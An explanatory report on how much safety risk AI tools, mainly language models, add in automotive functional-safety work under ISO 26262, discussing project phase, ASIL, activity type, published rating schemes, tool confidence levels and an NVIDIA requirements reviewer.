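# How critical is the use of AI in automotive safety engineering? Activity type, project phase and ASIL

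## The V-cycle, safety integrity levels and the jobs given to AI tools

Automotive safety engineers identify how a vehicle's systems could injure people, and they design, test and document those systems to keep the risk acceptably low. The main standard for electrical and electronic systems is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and ISO has since marked it for revision.

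Car makers and their suppliers now give parts of automotive safety engineering to AI tools, mostly large language models, which draft requirements, look for hazards, write code and produce tests. A mistake in any of these tasks can end up in a car. How much risk the tool adds depends on what kind of work it does, when in the project it does it, and how badly a failure of the vehicle system could hurt someone.

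### Down the V and up again

ISO uses a V as its reference model for development. The left stroke runs down from the whole vehicle to single pieces of hardware and software, and each step adds detail to the one above. The right stroke runs back up as engineers test the pieces, join them, test the joined system and finally test the vehicle. Each level of testing on the right checks the specification at the same height on the left.

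For example, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, worked through the first steps for a common hydraulic brake with antilock, traction and stability control. They did this work for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator.

The project starts with the item definition, which describes the system, its boundary and its surroundings. Becker and colleagues listed 23 functions, including controlling the brake pressure so that the wheels do not lock. The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) then lists the hazardous events and rates them. The analysts combined each function with seven guidewords, such as "less than intended", and found 171 malfunctions, 159 of which could lead to a vehicle hazard. For example, the antilock function briefly releases brake pressure at a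 slipping wheel. If it releases more than necessary, the car brakes less than the driver wants. This method produced nine hazards and a second method produced thirteen, and the analysts reconciled the two lists into nine.

The team then turns the hazards into safety goals, which are top-level requirements for the vehicle. One goal is that the system must prevent both weak braking and complete loss of braking in all operating conditions. Functional safety requirements describe what the system has to do to meet the goals. Becker and colleagues derived 198 of these requirements, including 91 for the electronic control module. A common requirement is that when the system detects a dangerous fault, it must reach a safe state before the fault can cause a hazardous event. The time allowed is often 150 to 250 milliseconds. For a fault in the antilock function, the safe state may be to switch that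 function off, warn the driver and leave ordinary hydraulic braking in place.

Becker and colleagues stop there, at the end of what ISO calls the concept phase, so the figures for the remaining steps are illustrative. The technical safety requirements come next and refer to actual components. One might require the control unit to treat a wheel-speed reading older than 50 milliseconds as missing, and to switch off the antilock function within another 50 milliseconds. Hardware and software engineers divide the work of meeting this requirement. The hardware needs a reliable clock, and the software needs a short routine that checks the age of each reading. The project reaches the bottom of the V when the engineers design and code that routine.

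The upward side of the V starts with unit tests. An engineer feeds the routine an old reading and checks whether it reports the reading as missing. Nouri (2026), in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, a doctoral thesis done with Volvo Cars, describes this stage and the ones after it. Coverage measures show how much of the code the unit tests have exercised, down to single branches. For integration tests, engineers put the software on its real control unit, connect the unit to sensors and valves, and then install the whole system in a vehicle. On a test bench, for instance, an engineer can cut the wheel-speed signal partway through a simulated stop. Safety validation, at the top right of the V, checks whether the finished car still stops safely, with a real driver, when the sensor fails.

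Verification checks that a work product meets its specification. A work product is any document, model, code file or result that the standard requires. Validation checks that the finished function is safe in use. A brake can pass every verification and still fail validation if its specification is wrong.

All the evidence goes into a safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough. Reviewers with some independence from the project check the safety case and other key documents. These checks are called confirmation measures in the standard. The company then decides whether to release the system.

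### From a hazard to an ASIL

The HARA rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and describes how well the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm.

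A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), or into QM (quality management). QM means that ordinary quality work is enough and that ISO 26262 imposes no safety requirements. When all three classes are 1 or above, the sum of their numbers determines the result. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

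The first two ratings below come from Becker and colleagues. The third comes from Van Eikema Hommes's *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (2016), which compares six standards for the same regulator.

| Situation and malfunction | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking at 40 to 100 km/h in heavy traffic; the brakes do not respond | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
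| Evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at 100 to 130 km/h; stability control fails to step in | S3 | E2 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Leaving a highway on a tight curve; adaptive cruise control does not slow the car enough | S3 | E2 | C1 at most | 6 at most | QM |

Severity is the same in all three rows. A hazard takes the worst rating it receives in any situation, so loss of braking is ASIL D whatever its rating in other driving situations. Becker and colleagues defined 201 driving situations for one brake system. The cruise-control hazard could also be rated above QM once analysts have assessed its other situations.

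These classes are judgements, and competent people disagree about them. For unintended acceleration, two brake analysts rated the same high-speed scenario C2 and C3 and never agreed. A difference of one class changes the ASIL by one level. Van Eikema Hommes objects more fundamentally that exposure and controllability let analysts rate a severe hazard lower, sometimes without valid statistics to justify it. The conservative alternative is to use severity alone, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does. Some in the car industry answer that this would make systems more expensive. ISO 26262 has kept all three scales, so an analyst's estimate of what drivers can cope with still helps determine how strictly a team must work.

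That decision affects many later steps. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a safety goal takes the ASIL of its hazard, and that the requirements engineers derive from the goal inherit it. The 50-millisecond requirement is therefore an ASIL D requirement, and so is the demand on the routine that implements it. (Under certain conditions, ASIL decomposition lets engineers split a requirement and lower the level of the parts.) The level also determines which methods the standard recommends. Salay and colleagues count 75 software techniques in the part of the standard that deals with software. One is independent parallel redundancy, in which a second channel does the same job as the first. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. If someone wrongly rates a hazard as B instead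 of D, engineers will therefore use weaker methods at many later steps, and every document below the rating can still look in order.

### Systematic faults

Electronics can fail in two ways. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable moment, and engineers can estimate how often this will happen. A systematic fault is a flaw that people or their tools introduce into the specification, the design or the production process. Every car built to that design has the flaw, and it causes harm whenever certain conditions occur together. Someone has to correct the design, because an identical replacement part would have the same flaw.

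Software has only systematic faults. Van Eikema Hommes points out that it does not wear out, and that most software-related accidents stem from flawed requirements rather than from code that departs from them. This matters a great deal for AI tools that write text, because requirements are text.

Suppose the brake requirement allows 500 milliseconds to respond to a lost wheel-speed signal, when it should allow 50. The programmer implements 500, and the tester, using the same document, writes a test that expects 500, so the test passes. Five years later, a corroded connector interrupts the signal during an emergency stop on a wet road. Becker and colleagues describe how, without new data, the control algorithm can continue its last command, which in this case is to release brake pressure. The safeguard works as specified, so it stops this only after half a second, well beyond the 150 to 250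 milliseconds that such systems typically allow. At 100 km/h, the car travels almost 14 metres in that time.

A wrong test lets an existing fault through rather than adding a new one to the car. If the test script never sends the outdated reading, the test will pass whether the code is good or bad. Engineers also can't count on finding the cause after a crash. Van Eikema Hommes reports from a study by the US National Academy of Sciences that failures in electronic systems, including software errors, may leave no physical trace.

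### AI in the car and AI in the office

An AI component, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, runs in the vehicle, so its errors occur on the road. An AI tool helps people develop or check the vehicle, which may itself contain no AI. The tool's errors can reach the road only through a work product, so people and other tools have a chance to find them first.

The distinction holds even when the tool writes the software. Salay and colleagues call a component "programmed" if it consists of code in a programming language, whether a person or a code generator wrote it, while a machine-learned component is a trained model. By this definition, a brake routine written by a language model is a programmed component. Engineers can read it line by line, trace it to a requirement and test it like any other code, which they cannot do with the inside of a neural network.

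The standards also treat AI in vehicles and development tools separately. ISO/PAS 8800, released in December 2024, gives guidance on AI inside road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers development tools through a scheme of tool confidence levels that predates the use of language models. *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, a 2025 slide deck giving the personal view of Ramesh, a General Motors engineer, lists AI-based tools among the subjects for planned extensions of ISO/PAS 8800. Until such guidance exists, a company that uses a language model as a development tool has to fit it into rules written with compilers and test programs in mind.

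### Language models, agents and their work

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It builds an answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece from a range of likely ones. Repeating a request can therefore produce a different answer, and so can changing its wording slightly. Training also favours likely text, which may not be true of a particular brake. A model can invent a figure such as "500 milliseconds" and present it in flawless requirements language, with the correct heading and a reference number. Engineers call such inventions hallucinations.

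An agent is a language model connected to other software in a loop. The software runs the model's output as a command, such as opening a file, compiling code or running a test, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the loop reaches a set limit. *Querying Large Automotive Software Models* (2025) compares agents with direct use of a model on descriptions of car software. The loop removes some errors because the model gets another attempt when its code does not compile. It does not catch the wrong time limit, because the code compiles with either 50 or 500.

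The appeal of such tools to a safety team is easy to see. One brake system, in the concept phase alone, gave Becker and colleagues 198 functional safety requirements and 722 possible causes of unsafe behaviour to write down and keep consistent. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) covers uses all the way from requirements to executable code. Evidence of actual practice is thinner, and it comes in very different strengths:

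| Place on the V | Job given to the AI tool | Reported by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Draft a HARA with several cooperating models | Nouri | Research prototype |
| Hazard analysis | Find unsafe interactions between vehicle features; generate risky driving scenarios | Ramesh | Under exploration at General Motors |
| Requirements | Help to write and manage requirements | Ramesh | Use or trial at General Motors |
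| Code | Suggest code to programmers | Ramesh | Commonplace at General Motors |
| Code | Restructure existing code | Ramesh | Use or trial at General Motors |
| Code | Write driving software, with simulation in the loop | Nouri | Research |
| Tests | Turn requirements into test cases, and test cases into test scripts | Ramesh | Use or trial at General Motors |
| After release | Link what happens on the road back to the design phase | Nouri | Research |

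Ramesh describes everyday use only for code suggestions, and the slides give no figures for how many engineers rely on them or for which systems. The other General Motors entries appear in a list that mixes established uses with exploratory studies. Another sign of industrial interest in AI for testing is a 2025 automotive case study on automating a complete software test process, cited in *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025), an interview study with practitioners. None of this shows how much AI-written material has gone into released ASIL D systems.

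Nouri's thesis, dated August 2026, reports that language models sped up the writing of rule-based driving functions through a conversation in a simulation environment. It also finds a role for them in safety concepts and monitoring, with less involvement from engineers and with safeguards around the models. Reducing engineers' involvement is the reason to buy such a tool, but it also worries Ramesh, for whom verification and validation become more crucial as people see less of the development themselves.

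## What criticality means for a use of AI

Criticality is the safety risk that one particular use of an AI tool adds to the vehicle. It depends on the answers to three questions:

1. How likely is the tool to put an error into a work product, or to miss an error that is already there?
2. How likely is that error to pass every remaining check and reach the released vehicle?
3. How bad could the result be?

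A "use" means one tool doing one task on one work product at one point in the project. The same language model might draft brake requirements in February, check them in June and summarise the final test results in November. Those are three uses, and each needs its own assessment. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) also treats risk as coming from how people use a model, not from the model alone.

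The word "adds" implies a comparison with the same work done without the tool, in which people also make mistakes. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), a Chalmers University thesis by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld on continuous software delivery in cars, quotes a functional safety engineer who considers it less error-prone to give an AI tool the context than to copy and paste from old documents, as people usually do. If that is true for a given task, the tool lowers the risk, as long as the later checks stay the same.

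### Where the answers come from

Take the 50-millisecond limit on old wheel-speed readings again, and suppose that a language model drafts the requirement and writes 500.

The type of activity mainly determines how likely such a mistake is. When the model drafts a new requirement, it may have to supply the number, and it can invent one. When it moves an approved requirement into a new template, the right number is already there, so a wrong one is less likely. A tool that only checks requirements can't change the number, but it can fail to flag that 500 is wrong.

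The project phase mainly determines whether the mistake escapes. If the model writes 500 early on, then reviewers, programmers, testers and the people who validate the finished car all have a chance to notice. If it does so in a late correction, after the vehicle tests, there may be one reviewer left. (A simple count of later checks flatters the early use, because tests written from the wrong requirement will agree with it.)

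The ASIL is the main guide to the third question, how bad the result could be. The brake is rated ASIL D. The same tenfold error in the time limit for a seat-heater lamp, rated QM, would be a nuisance. The ASIL doesn't fit the question exactly, because it reflects more than severity. The stability-control failure that Becker and colleagues rated ASIL B can be as deadly as an ASIL D failure.

When a model helps with the HARA, the ASIL is part of its output. If the model wrongly rates loss of braking as QM, a team that relies on that rating to judge how critical the use of AI was will conclude that it was harmless. For such uses, criticality has to be judged by the highest ASIL that the hazard could plausibly warrant.

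The three answers also influence each other. A higher ASIL brings stricter methods and more independent reviewers, which makes escape less likely. An AI checker can make escape more likely if the team drops a human review because of it. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) suggests that as AI systems make fewer errors, people will probably oversee them less, so each remaining error is less likely to be spotted. In an invented example, if a tool gets 10 requirements in 100 wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, one wrong requirement gets through. One also gets through if a better tool gets 2 in 100 wrong but the reviewers, now used to good output, catch half of the mistakes.

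### Why the answers cannot be multiplied

The first two answers are probabilities, so multiplying them makes sense, provided the second refers to the kind of errors this tool makes. Multiplying the result by a score for the ASIL does not make sense, because the ASIL is only an ordered scale. D demands more than B, but the scale doesn't define how much more.

If uses of AI are ranked by multiplying a score for the chance that an error reaches the car by a number for the ASIL, the ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one use has a score of 3 and touches an ASIL B requirement, while another has a score of 1 and touches an ASIL D requirement. If A to D count as 1 to 4, the first use gets 6 and the second gets 4. If they count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which keeps the levels in the same order, the first gets 30 and the second gets 1,000.

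The car industry has already had this argument over failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. These ratings closely resemble the three questions of criticality. Teams traditionally multiplied them into a "risk priority number". Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020), in *dP-FMEA*, object that the ratings are ordinal, so their product is not a meaningful measure. On the occurrence scale they reproduce from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a rating of 8 stands for failures in about 2% of cases and a rating of 4 for about 0.01%. Halving the rating from 8 to 4 therefore means about 200 times fewer failures but only halves the risk priority number.

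In an example from Quality Digest, one failure has ratings of 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another has 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the ratings gives 240 for both, although the first failure can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. AIAG and the VDA, the German car industry association, stopped multiplying the ratings in their joint handbook of April 2019, according to Bioprocess Online. They now use a table that assigns an action priority to each combination of ratings and gives severity the most weight. SAE International added the same method to its own FMEA standard in 2021.

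One use of AI is more critical than another if it is worse on one of the three questions and at least as bad on the other two. This comparison needs no arithmetic. When one use is worse on one question but better on another, people have to decide beforehand which combinations are more critical and record the decision in a table. ISO 26262 determines the ASIL this way. Adding the severity, exposure and controllability numbers is a handy way to remember the table, but the sum has no other meaning.

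### What criticality is easily confused with

The ASIL of a function can overstate or understate how critical a use of AI on it is, though teams often use ASIL to judge this. Suppose engineers have written and reviewed all the unit tests for an ASIL D brake routine, then ask a model for extra ones. If the extra tests are useless, the car is no less safe, provided nobody cut the original tests because they expected more from the model. Suppose instead that a model summarizes the final test logs for an ASIL B stability-control function, managers use the summary to decide on release, and it omits a failed run. Few people will open the raw logs once they have the summary. The second use is more critical, despite the lower ASIL.

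Autonomy, meaning how much a tool does without a person's approval, is another poor substitute for criticality. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) presents an AI reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, chip maker NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. The tool can only comment on requirements, and people make every decision. Even so, its developers place it in the class of tools that can introduce or mask errors (TI2 in ISO 26262), because a defect it fails to report may stay hidden until late in the project or affect safety.

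Di Miscio and Saracino justify the reviewer partly by scale. Comparing thousands of documents and other artefacts with one another by hand would involve tens of millions of pairs and take tens of thousands of engineering days. For the same reason, engineers can't double-check every clean result. They therefore tune the tool to raise too many alarms rather than too few, and rule that its findings must never be the sole evidence that requirements are adequate. Both measures address the second question, about escape, which the tool's lack of editing rights doesn't settle.

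A highly autonomous tool can also be fairly harmless. An agent might run unsupervised overnight, feeding random inputs to the brake software and recording any crashes. Engineers then reproduce each crash before they act on it, and they run the planned tests whatever the agent found.

Project risk means cost and delay. Suppose a model specifies a sensor that doesn't fit the control unit's connector. The first integration test reveals the problem, and the redesign delays the project by three months. This use of AI was expensive but not very critical, because the error never had a realistic chance of reaching a customer. In the example of the summary with the missing test run, the project finishes on time and within budget, but the car has a fault.

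The two kinds of risk are easy to mix up because both depend on timing. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld repeat the common finding that a mistake costs much more to fix when it is found late. The FMEA detection scale combines the two risks. According to the AIAG and VDA corrections to their handbook (2020), a proven test method gets a rating of 7, near the bad end, if the test is planned so late that a failure could delay production, even though it may catch the fault just as reliably as an earlier test. The poor rating is reasonable for a production manager, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the fault will reach the road.

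### Published ways of rating AI use

Otten and colleagues at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe have the most fully developed scheme for language models in engineering. It combines four levels of autonomy with three levels of impact.

At autonomy level 0 (assisted), the model improves what the user gives it. At level 1 (guided), it puts forward ideas of its own and the user approves each action. At level 2 (supervised), it carries out a whole task, such as producing a set of requirements, while a person monitors it. At level 3 (fully automated), its output goes into use without supervision. Impact is low if the consequences of an error are minimal or reversible, and medium if mistakes can spread into later steps. It is high if the model directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or the use of sensitive or compliance-relevant data. The combination gives one of four risk classes:

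| Risk class | Autonomy and impact | Examples | What the framework asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Both low | Help with documentation, looking things up | Normal quality management and a plausibility check by a person |
| Low | Moderate autonomy or limited impact | Summaries, consistency checks on requirements | Continuous monitoring and some explanation of the output |
| Medium | Medium to high autonomy, moderate to high impact | Generating requirements, deriving test cases | Validation before deployment, and a person to confirm the results |
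| High | High autonomy, critical or safety-relevant impact | Output that directly affects control logic or verification results | Comprehensive validation, fallbacks and an assurance process like a safety case |

Otten and colleagues link their scheme to the HARA. Impact corresponds to severity, and autonomy corresponds to controllability because it determines how far a person can step in and correct the model. Exposure would correspond to how often and how widely people use the model, but the matrix does not include it.

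Autonomy is narrower than controllability because it covers only the person using the AI and leaves out the reviewers, test benches and vehicle tests that come afterwards. A test case that a model derives in the first month of a project therefore gets the same class as one it derives in the last week. The scheme also does not use ASIL. Its medium impact level covers mistakes that affect cost, performance, safety or quality, which puts project risk and safety risk on one scale.

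One of the two worked examples from Otten and colleagues is a requirements checker that flags problems and suggests new wording. They rate it low risk, with autonomy level 1 and medium impact, because they expect the user, who approves every change, to detect deviations immediately. That reasoning works for bad suggestions, which the user sees, but not for a bad requirement that the checker passes without comment, which is the failure that worried the developers of the similar NVIDIA tool. The risk class would also be the same for brake requirements and radio requirements. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation.

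In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) keep autonomy and impact and add the observability of the artefacts that the model produces. They call this the IAO taxonomy in an extended version of the talk. Observability is an improvement if it means how easily people can see that something is wrong with the output. Engineers can compile and run code, but they can't inspect a hazard that is missing from a list. Observability therefore directly affects escape. It doesn't replace the project phase, because code is as easy to inspect in the last month as in the first, but fewer people will inspect it. The taxonomy has no separate dimension for the ASIL. Thomas and Wagner also examine why engineers trust these tools, and they count unwarranted rejection as a risk alongside over-reliance.

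Göpfert and colleagues at the German research centre Jülich do include the project phase. In a single sentence, they list what the severity of the risks depends on: the product, its application, the design stage and its closeness to production, the AI system, and whether people validate the results. The list covers many of the factors needed to judge criticality, but they define no levels and give no rule for combining the factors. Their paper concentrates on highly autonomous design of physical products and excludes pure software development. They also assume that systems which only alert engineers to potential errors carry low risk, but the masking problem undermines this.

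Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld asked how much safety work people would hand over to AI. They interviewed twelve practitioners and researchers, mapped the safety work in ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI inside road vehicles, and revised the map after interviewing six more practitioners. A person "in the loop" takes an active part in the work, while a person "on the loop" supervises it and can intervene.

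| Work under ISO/PAS 8800 | Helpfulness of AI | Scope for automation | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the safety lifecycle | High | Medium | In the loop |
| Safety assurance argument | High | Medium | In the loop |
| Safety requirements | Medium | Low | In the loop |
| Managing data | High | High | In the loop; on the loop for some tasks |
| Verification | Medium | High | In the loop |
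| Validation | Medium | Medium | In the loop |

Criticality could explain the low score for requirements. It could also explain the gap between verification and validation, since validation calls for more judgement about the real world. But the map shows what people find acceptable, which depends only partly on risk. The interviewees' main reason for keeping a person involved was accountability, since an AI system can't bear legal responsibility. Most still wanted a person involved when asked to imagine AI that worked as well as their best colleague. The map also has no ASIL axis and concerns the development of AI components, and nobody has yet tried it in a real project.

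The thesis contains a second map, which scores how prominent five clauses of the specification are in each development phase. Planning has the highest total, 12, and release has the lowest, 9. Anyone who took this for a criticality scale would get it backwards, because few checks remain at release. The scores show where the compliance work falls. (The totals also come from adding up ordinal scores from 1 to 3, so a difference of one or two points means little.)

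### Phase, ASIL and activity type in one scale

As of December 2026, no published standard or paper appears to combine project phase, ASIL and activity type in one scale. The nearest established standard comes from aviation.

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that the evidence a tool needs under the aviation software standard DO-178C depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the level of the software. Together, these determine a tool qualification level (TQL) from 1, the most demanding, to 5. The software levels are lettered in the opposite order to ASILs, with A the most critical. The table below combines Pothon's account with a summary by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools.

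| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team has dropped or reduced another check because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with all other checks in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-178C relies on several verification filters in a row, and Pothon describes the middle row of the table as the removal of one of them. A program that checks code against a coding standard belongs in the bottom row if the team relies on it for that check alone. If the team also skips some other verification because of it, the program moves up to the middle row and needs more evidence at levels A and B. The standard thus combines the kind of activity, the loss of a check and the stakes in a table instead of multiplying them.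 The number of remaining filters doesn't affect the result, so a tool that rewrites code after the last flight test gets the same level as one that writes the first draft.

The automotive and general standards each address part of what makes a use of AI critical. ISO 26262 assesses tools by what an error could do and how likely someone is to detect it. The ASIL matters only when a company selects qualification methods. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, classifies AI by how people use it. ISO/IEC is also preparing a specification on the subject, TS 22440, whose part on application examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, 2025) uses a systematic hazard analysis to find risks in the tools and in how people interact with them, and proposes validation practices and training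 to manage those risks.

Eskube's *Tiered Governance Model for AI Usage in the Safety Lifecycle*, an internal brainstorming draft from May 2026, does combine the three factors. One of its ten work items is a "criticality axis" made up of V-cycle phase, ASIL and activity type. The draft proposes that criticality rises as a project advances, because fewer later checks remain, and that the ASIL of the affected requirements then modifies the risk. It would use this axis alongside a second classification, based on who controls the tool: everyday office support, an engineer's private use for technical work, or an officially shared tool. Eskube considers private technical use the riskiest, because it directly affects safety and managers often don't know about it. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote a requirement has no reason to check it for invented numbers. The criticality axis is still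 an open item without levels or a table, so a company that wants to use it has to work out how to rate the combinations itself.

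## Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262 and how AI tools fare under them

Clause 11 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) gives car makers and suppliers a procedure for deciding how far they can trust a development tool, and it covers language models as well as compilers. A company first classifies each use of a tool by what a malfunction could do and how likely someone is to notice it. If the classification requires it, the company then qualifies the tool by gathering evidence that users can rely on it. Language models fit into the classification fairly easily but are very hard to qualify, so companies have a strong incentive to place their AI tools at the level that needs no qualification.

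### Clause 11 step by step

The company first describes how it will use the tool. According to *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021), it records the tool's identity, configuration, use case and operating environment, the highest ASIL involved, and the planned qualification methods. For the brake, the company might record that a specific version of a model, with a specific prompt and set of reference documents, drafts software requirements up to ASIL D.

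The company next determines the tool impact (TI). It may choose TI1 only if it can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related system nor fail to detect one. Otherwise the tool is TI2. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, suggest that a tool is TI1 if its output never flows into safety-related parts and it plays no role in verification. A language model that writes meeting invitations would therefore be TI1, while one that drafts or checks requirements would be TI2.

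The tool error detection (TD) rating describes how confident the company is that it will prevent or detect a malfunction and the faulty output. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium, and TD3 for low or unknown. The measures behind this confidence can be inside the tool or in later steps of the project, as ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* points out. (ZVEI is the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association.) The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

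| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) causes a lot of confusion. Bagnara explains TCL1 as "low confidence" and TCL3 as "high confidence", meaning the confidence that the company needs to have in the tool itself. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains them the other way round, meaning the confidence that a malfunction will do no harm. At TCL1 the company needs little confidence in the tool because it expects to catch the tool's errors elsewhere.

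TCL1 requires no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the company chooses among four qualification methods, and this choice is the first step where the ASIL matters. The descriptions below follow Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials*, and the recommendations come from TASKING, a compiler vendor.

| Method | What the company has to show | ASIL A and B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Earlier use for the same purpose under similar conditions | Highly recommended | Highly recommended at TCL2, recommended at TCL3 | Recommended |
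| Evaluation of the tool development process | The supplier followed a suitable process, judged against a national or international standard | Highly recommended | Highly recommended at TCL2, recommended at TCL3 | Recommended |
| Validation of the software tool | Tests showing that the errors identified in the analysis don't occur or that someone will detect them | Recommended | Recommended at TCL2, highly recommended at TCL3 | Highly recommended |
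| Development in accordance with a safety standard | The supplier developed the tool under a standard such as ISO 26262 | Recommended | Recommended at TCL2, highly recommended at TCL3 | Highly recommended |

The recommendations for TCL2 and TCL3 tools therefore differ only at ASIL C. (Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends the fourth method for any TCL2 tool, which contradicts TASKING's entry for ASIL D.) The company documents the evaluation and any qualification, and an independent party carries out a confirmation review.

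The ASIL does not affect a tool's confidence level, so an AI tool classified as TCL1 needs no qualification even when it is used on ASIL D brakes.

The classification also ignores how often the tool goes wrong. TI covers only whether an error is possible, and TD covers only whether someone will catch it. A detection rate that is good enough for a tool that rarely fails may therefore be far too low for one that fails often. Suppose later checks catch 99% of the errors from both a compiler and a language model. Both tools could get TI2, TD1 and TCL1. If the compiler makes one error in the project, it has a 1% chance of escaping, but if the model gets 100 requirements wrong, one of them escapes on average.

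### The same tool at different levels

A TCL applies to one use of a tool in one process. ZVEI gives the example of a program that generates C code from a model. If nobody tests the code systematically, the generator is TD3 and therefore TCL3. If engineers verify all the code with tests, reviews and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it), the same generator is TD1 and TCL1. It also gets TCL1 if a special checker examines the output, or if engineers compare the output with code from a second generator.

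The same reasoning applies to a language model. The ratings in this table are illustrative:

| What the model does | What happens next | TI | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes invitations to project meetings | Nobody builds or checks anything with them | TI1 | Any | TCL1 |
| Writes the brake routine | Engineers review and analyse all the code and test it with their own tests | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
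| Writes the brake routine and its tests | One engineer reviews both | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Summarises the final test logs | Managers decide on release from the summary alone | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

A vendor therefore can't sell a tool that "is" TCL1. Bagnara calls talk of certified tools a marketing hoax, because a company can only qualify a tool in the context of its own use. Siemens, itself a vendor, agrees that no tool "achieves" a TCL and advises buyers to check whether the vendor's reasoning fits their own process. ZVEI warns that a change to the process, such as removing a redundant tool, may invalidate the argument for a TCL. For example, a team that gives its language model TCL1 because two engineers review every requirement has to redo the classification if one of them moves to another project.

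Companies can also use this flexibility to lower a TCL. Slotosch and colleagues analysed an industrial chain of 37 tools with 136 use cases for automotive software. In the original process, 11 tools needed qualification, but only one did after the team added checks. Most of the checks took little effort, such as having users inspect a log of the commands sent to the compiler. Reducing the need for qualification this way is legitimate if people carry out the checks. In this project, the developers who used the tools reviewed the proposed checks, and the team dropped those that weren't feasible.

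### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

Di Miscio and Saracino apply this classification to a language-model tool in their June 2026 slides. Their tool reviews the software requirements of DriveOS, checking how they break down into more detailed requirements and whether they are correct, complete and consistent.

The analysis divides the tool's work into eight phases. In the first three, conventional software starts the service, accepts a request and fetches the requirements from a knowledge base. In the fourth and fifth, which Di Miscio and Saracino call hybrid, the tool prepares the text for search and combines the relevant pieces into an input for the language model. Specialised agents analyse this input in the sixth phase, the only one in which the model dominates. Conventional software then stores the results and transfers them to a database.

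For each phase, the developers examine which errors could reach the output. Their published table contains four:

| Error | Phase | Possible result | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed input from the knowledge base | 3 | False alarms, missed defects or unintelligible text | Prevention by the user and the input tool; detection in the reviewer |
| Malformed output to the database | 8 | A flipped flag that turns a finding into its opposite | Prevention by the user and at the interface; detection in the database tool |
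| False positive: an alarm about a sound requirement | 6 | An engineer misinterprets the finding, with rework and a possible effect on safety | Mitigation in the tool; workflow guardrails; detection in later activities |
| False negative: silence about a defective requirement | 6 | The defect comes to light late, with rework and an effect on safety | Mitigation in the tool; workflow guardrails; detection in later activities |

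This breakdown is useful because it separates ordinary software faults from the model's mistakes. Engineers can test for a flipped flag as they would in any program, and they know which component should detect it. The defences against the model's mistakes are much less specific. The table also has no separate entry for the hybrid phases. If the fifth phase leaves out the one requirement that contradicts the requirement under review, the model cannot find the contradiction. The result looks like a false negative from the sixth phase, but a better model would not fix it.

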